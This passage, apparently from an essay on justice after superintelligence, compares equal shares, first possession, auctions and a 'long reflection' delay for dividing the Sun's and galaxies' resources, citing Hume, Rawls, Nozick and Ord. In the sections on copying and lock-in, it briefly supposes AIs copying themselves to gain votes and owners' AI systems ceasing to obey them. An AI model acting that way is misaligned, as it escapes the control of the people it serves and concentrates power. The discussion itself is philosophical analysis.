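Superintelligence puts more strain on the theory's assumption that the parties are roughly equal in power. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us, and thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. Rawls similarly assumed that people are close enough in strength that no one can dominate the rest. Taken literally, this would leave humans with no claims of justice once machines were strong enough, however scarce energy was. Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that such theories handle people with severe disabilities and other animals badly for the same reason. Her objection is a good one, since being unable to fight back seems a poor reason for having no claim to a share.

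### Four ways to divide the resources

Equal shares are the easiest rule to state. If eight billion people split the Sun's output equally, each would get about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,400 times what all of humanity uses now. Each could also have about two and a half of the galaxies within reach, so disputes over shares would have little to do with anyone's comfort.

The result is very different if digital minds count too. The table divides the Sun's output equally among increasing numbers of claimants, and each total includes the eight billion people.

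| Claimants | Watts each | Combined power of the eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 19 trillion times humanity's use today |
| 10¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 150 million times |
| 10²⁰ | 3.8 million | 1,500 times |
| 10²⁴ | 380 | about one-seventh |

With 10²⁴ claimants, each would still have nearly twice the 200 watts assumed earlier for a mind's upkeep, but the human population would have less power than it has today.

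Equal shares also reward copying. If officials recalculated the shares whenever new minds appeared, one person could make eight billion copies in 33 doublings, and the copies would hold half of everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same problem for votes, because one vote per AI would give power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. One remedy is to divide resources once and require anyone who creates a mind to provide for it. Nobody could then gain by copying, but minds with poor or careless creators would start with almost nothing through no fault of their own.

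Resources can be divided by first possession without a list of claimants. The English philosopher John Locke thought people could claim unowned land by working it, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. That condition is easy to meet while most stars are unclaimed, but not when someone takes the last one. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this problem affects earlier claims too. If taking the last plot is wrong because it leaves nothing for others, then taking the second-last is wrong because it leaves nobody free to take the last, and so on back to the first. He therefore proposed a weaker condition, that taking something must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed unowned.

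A swarm owner who kept Earth sunlit and sold cheap power could pass Nozick's test while gaining the means to dominate everyone else. A rule of first possession also encourages the race that the models of expansion describe and rewards those who started with the best rockets.

An auction would replace the race by giving each resource to the highest bidder. The result could still be very unequal, because richer bidders could buy more. Splitting the proceeds equally would help only if the price were high, and an early auction of distant resources would raise almost nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a dollar due in 1,000 years is worth less than 10⁻⁴¹ dollars today, so an unusually patient buyer could get whole galaxies for very little money. Short leases would avoid this, since later users would have to bid again, but someone would need the power to evict tenants who stayed on.

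In the 100-unit example, equal shares and an auction could lead to the same use of energy. With 33 units each, A and B would have about 37 to spare, which C could buy or borrow to use 70 in all. But under equal shares C would need their agreement, and A and B could withhold their spare energy if C began to threaten them.

The fourth option is to delay settlement beyond the Solar System until people have had time to think. Toby Ord calls such a period a "long reflection". During a pause of 1,000 years, the expansion of the universe would put only about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range.

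Stone has another reason for caution. If each of a billion independent settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a disaster that could spread across the galaxy, about 1,000 would start one. This assumes that such disasters are physically possible, and Stone is only about 60 per cent confident of the danger. A central authority could reduce the number of independent risks, but one bad decision by that authority would affect everyone.

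Delay is also the hardest rule to enforce, because one group that launched early could gain what everyone else had given up. Stone acknowledges that a government strong enough to stop every launch might never surrender that power. Unless the pause also limited swarm building, it would give whoever controlled most of the sunlight more time to become unbeatable.

### How early shares could become permanent

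A lead in matter and sunlight may not fade the way Davidson expects an economic lead to fade, because nobody can make another Sun. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that if star systems are easy to defend, their first allocation could last indefinitely.

The same work describes how owners might also lock in what the resources are used for. A ruler could store a set of values in AI systems that would copy them exactly and enforce them. Machines built to enforce a treaty could keep enforcing it after both sides regretted it. Parents might alter their children's minds so that the children would never question the arrangement.

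In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal split the newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. England, France and the Netherlands had not agreed to this and founded colonies anyway. Russia's expansion into Siberia lasted much longer because Russians occupied and defended the land. A working swarm would likewise be a more durable claim than a certificate for a distant galaxy.

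Several things could still undo an early allocation. Owners might change their minds, sell, or give resources away. Their AI systems might stop obeying them, or stronger rivals might attack while the swarm was still small. Governments could break up holdings through taxes and land reform for as long as they were stronger than the owners. Later, civilizations from elsewhere might arrive with their own claims.

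People could also make the first allocation small. A thousandth of the Sun's output, split equally, would give every living person more than twice the power all humanity uses today. The rest could stay unassigned until people knew more about what they wanted and who else had a claim. But someone would have to guard the unassigned part, and would be well placed to take it.
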